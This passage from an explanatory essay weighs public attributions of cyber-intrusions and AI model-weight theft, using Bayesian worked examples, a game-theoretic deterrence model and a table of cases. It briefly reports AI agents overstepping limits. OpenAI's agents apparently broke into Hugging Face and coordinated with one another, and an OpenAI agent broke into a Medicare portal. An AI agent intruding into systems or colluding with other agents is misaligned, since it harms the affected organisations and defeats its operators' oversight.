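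Several outlets repeated the Justice Department's mistaken press release about QTFY, the Chinese hacking group. ABC Audio's *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted US government agencies for years* (2026) checked the claim about NASA against the court documents, which was more useful than any number of articles repeating the release.

Shared origins can be harder to spot when reports look different. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* draws on both OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the Hugging Face attack, while InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) covers the outside investigation. But METR's transcripts came from OpenAI, so the main separate source is Hugging Face's own logs.

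An examiner may also be only partly independent. If the forensic examiner in the example began with the government's file and would probably repeat its mistakes, his finding might be only twice as likely after a theft as without one. The chance that a theft occurred would then rise from 56% to 71% instead of 91%.

#### A claim that shifts

The 91% applies to the claim that someone stole the weights. Suppose the outsider then learns that the examiner found signs only of a break-in, and is now 91% sure that someone got in. If three in ten such intruders copy the weights, the chance of theft is 0.91 × 0.3, or about 27%.

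The claim can also grow to include who committed the theft. If the examiner did find signs of theft, but there is only a 70% chance that the accused state committed it, the chance that the whole accusation is true is 0.91 × 0.7, or 64%. Writing down the exact claim at the start makes both changes easier to notice.

#### Numbers that are guesses

Nobody knows how often governments announce thefts that did not happen. Before the announcement, an outsider could reasonably have put the probability of a theft between 10% and 30%. They could also have judged the announcement 1.7 to 10 times as likely if a theft had happened as if it had not. These ranges put the probability of a theft after the announcement between 16% and 81%, so quoting "56%" as a result would be misleading.

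Wherever the outsider starts in that range, the denial lowers the chance of theft by less than one percentage point, and the independent finding raises it to between 60% and 97%. The finding therefore makes theft more likely than not, but that conclusion depends on the factor of eight, which is also a guess. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about and which new evidence would bring them closer together.

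### How a wrong judgement changes behaviour

Governments may punish a state based on such a judgement, and potential attackers can take the likely mistakes into account. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible, and decides whether to retaliate.

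The defender gains an amount *y* by hitting the guilty party, but gets *y* − 1, which is a loss, by hitting an innocent one. If the chance that a suspect is guilty is *b*, the expected gain from retaliating is

*by* + (1 − *b*)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *b*),

so the defender should retaliate only if *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. With *y* at 0.25, it needs to be more than 75% sure. If the percentages in the invented example measured the guilt of a particular state, the government's announcement alone would not justify retaliation, but the forensic finding would.

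The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and there are real examples of each:

- *A false alarm.* In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party had staged it as a test.
- *A detection failure.* While Stuxnet was damaging its centrifuges, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.
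- *Misidentification.* In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

#### Hiding behind the usual suspect

The main result is that when one state attacks more often, it encourages others to do the same. After every incident, the defender suspects that state more and the others less, so the others face less risk of retaliation.

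Attackers may also imitate one another. In the model, the most attractive states to imitate are those that attack often and those whose attacks are easy to recognise. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain American caution towards China, whose reputation gives other hackers a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* applies the argument to Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software. The article attributes the United States' failure to retaliate to doubt about who was responsible.

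The same reasoning should apply to stolen AI models. If the public assumes that China is behind every theft, then other states, criminal gangs and departing employees have less to fear, and China can more easily claim that someone framed it.

#### When better evidence makes things worse

The paper gives two kinds of case in which better attribution does not deter attackers. In the first, a single attacker faces a defender who retaliates only if guilt is at least 50% likely. A suspicious signal appears in three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of quiet periods. The attacker settles on attacking 25% of the time, so a suspicious signal leaves the defender exactly 50% sure of guilt. The defender retaliates after two-thirds of such signals.

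Investigators then discover a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. Attribution is certain in those cases, but the suspicious signal now appears without the code in only half of attacks, so it is weaker evidence than before. The defender retaliates after only a third of the signals without the code, and the attacker strikes 33% of the time instead of 25%. Similarly, once an accuser has published conclusive proof in one case, its next accusation looks weaker to readers if it lacks such proof.

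In the second exception, a defender starts to notice attacks that it used to miss but often blames the wrong party for them. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran then begins to detect every Israeli attack, but many of the newly detected attacks look like Saudi ones. Iran is no longer sure enough to blame either country, so it stops retaliating, and both attack at every opportunity.

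Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because the defender can trust each remaining alarm more. This suggests that an ally who points out a false accusation is helping the accuser, though the accuser may not see it that way. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

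These results are proofs about a simplified model, and nobody has tested them on real thefts. The model assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, though the paper argues that partial knowledge would have the same effects. It also assumes that the defender never wants to punish an innocent state, so it does not cover a government looking for a pretext.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

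Well-known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often disclosures are false, since they became well known because somebody disputed or corrected them. Suppose that 90 of 100 disclosures are accurate, and that journalists write about all ten false ones but only nine of the accurate ones. Readers of that coverage may conclude that more than half of disclosures are false, when the true figure is 10%.

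Other gaps have the opposite effect. No list of cases includes undetected thefts or unexposed false denials. Some incidents come to light only because somebody happened to look, as with the three intrusions Anthropic found after the attack on Hugging Face.

Security firms also choose what to publish. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) analysed 629 reports by such firms and 71 by independent research centres, covering 2009 to 2018. It argues that the firms use public reports as advertising, and so prefer to cover unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble paying customers. Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 22 made these their main subject.

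The firms' reports may also distort who appears responsible. When the firms attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named one of those three in only six of 17. According to the paper, the centres are also biased, because they concentrate on civil society, so neither set gives the true proportions. But an outsider who relies only on commercial reports to estimate the chance that China stole a model will probably start too high.

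A small but complete set of incidents would be a better guide than a large set of famous ones. A regulator could compile one by requiring a few developers to report every incident over a fixed period, including trivial ones, and then publishing how many were already publicly known.

The table shows where the main cases stood on 4 December 2026. Most are American or became public through American companies and newspapers, which is another bias.

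| Case | First claim | Evidence shown | Outside check | Later change | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2014 | North Korea attacked the studio | Similar malware and addresses, later a long affidavit | Security firms linked the tools to one group | The evidence grew much stronger | Attribution has held up, but no court has tested it |
| Linwei Ding, 2024 | A Google engineer stole AI secrets | Google's records and his own accounts | Jury trial | Conviction in 2026 | Theft proved; no proof that China received the secrets |
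| Illinois water pump, 2011 | A foreign hacker destroyed a pump | One login from Russia | Federal investigators and the contractor who had logged in | Authorities found no intrusion | False |
| Kudankulam, 2019 | The plant denied any attack | None | A public malware sample | The operator confirmed an infection a day later | Infection established; nothing public shows that it reached the reactor controls |
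| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | Hackers took it from a crash file | A technical explanation, but no logs of the theft | Cyber Safety Review Board | Microsoft admitted that it had found no such file | Intrusion established; source of the key unknown |
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | None, as OpenAI did not tell the public | None | None | The press revealed it in 2024 | Intrusion acknowledged; nobody outside has tested OpenAI's view of the culprit |
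| China's time centre, 2025 | The NSA broke in | Dates, tools and a technical report | None with access to the centre's logs | None | Intrusion reasonably likely; culprit uncertain |
| Distillation, 2026 | Chinese laboratories copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale | Counts, methods and company names, but no account records | Reuters confirmed the general practice from public papers | Officials named six companies | Large-scale querying fairly likely; its direction and benefit uncertain |
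| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unidentified AI agents broke in | Reconstruction from logs | OpenAI's matching records, then METR and Redwood | OpenAI admitted responsibility; outsiders revised the motive | Intrusion and operator established; OpenAI's claim of no impact on its customers' data unchecked |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | An OpenAI agent broke in | A description of the flaw | Services Australia confirmed the flaw | None of substance | Intrusion established; harm apparently slight |
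| QTFY, 2026 | Seven federal bodies were victims | Affidavit and technical indicators | Lumen had tracked the same infrastructure | "Victims" became "targets" after two days | Campaign well supported; published intrusion claims cover three of the seven |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Intruders reached keys in some accounts | Company bulletins | A firm that Fireworks hired, and customers' own inquiries | Fireworks added billing data, datasets and incomplete models | Two breaches confirmed; the first estimate of scope was too low |
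| Outages of November 2026 | No cyberattack | Detailed causes from Microsoft and the FAA, little from others | Rival contractors' accounts of the FAA failure | Explanations became more specific | Accident well supported for Microsoft and the FAA; readers must largely trust the others |
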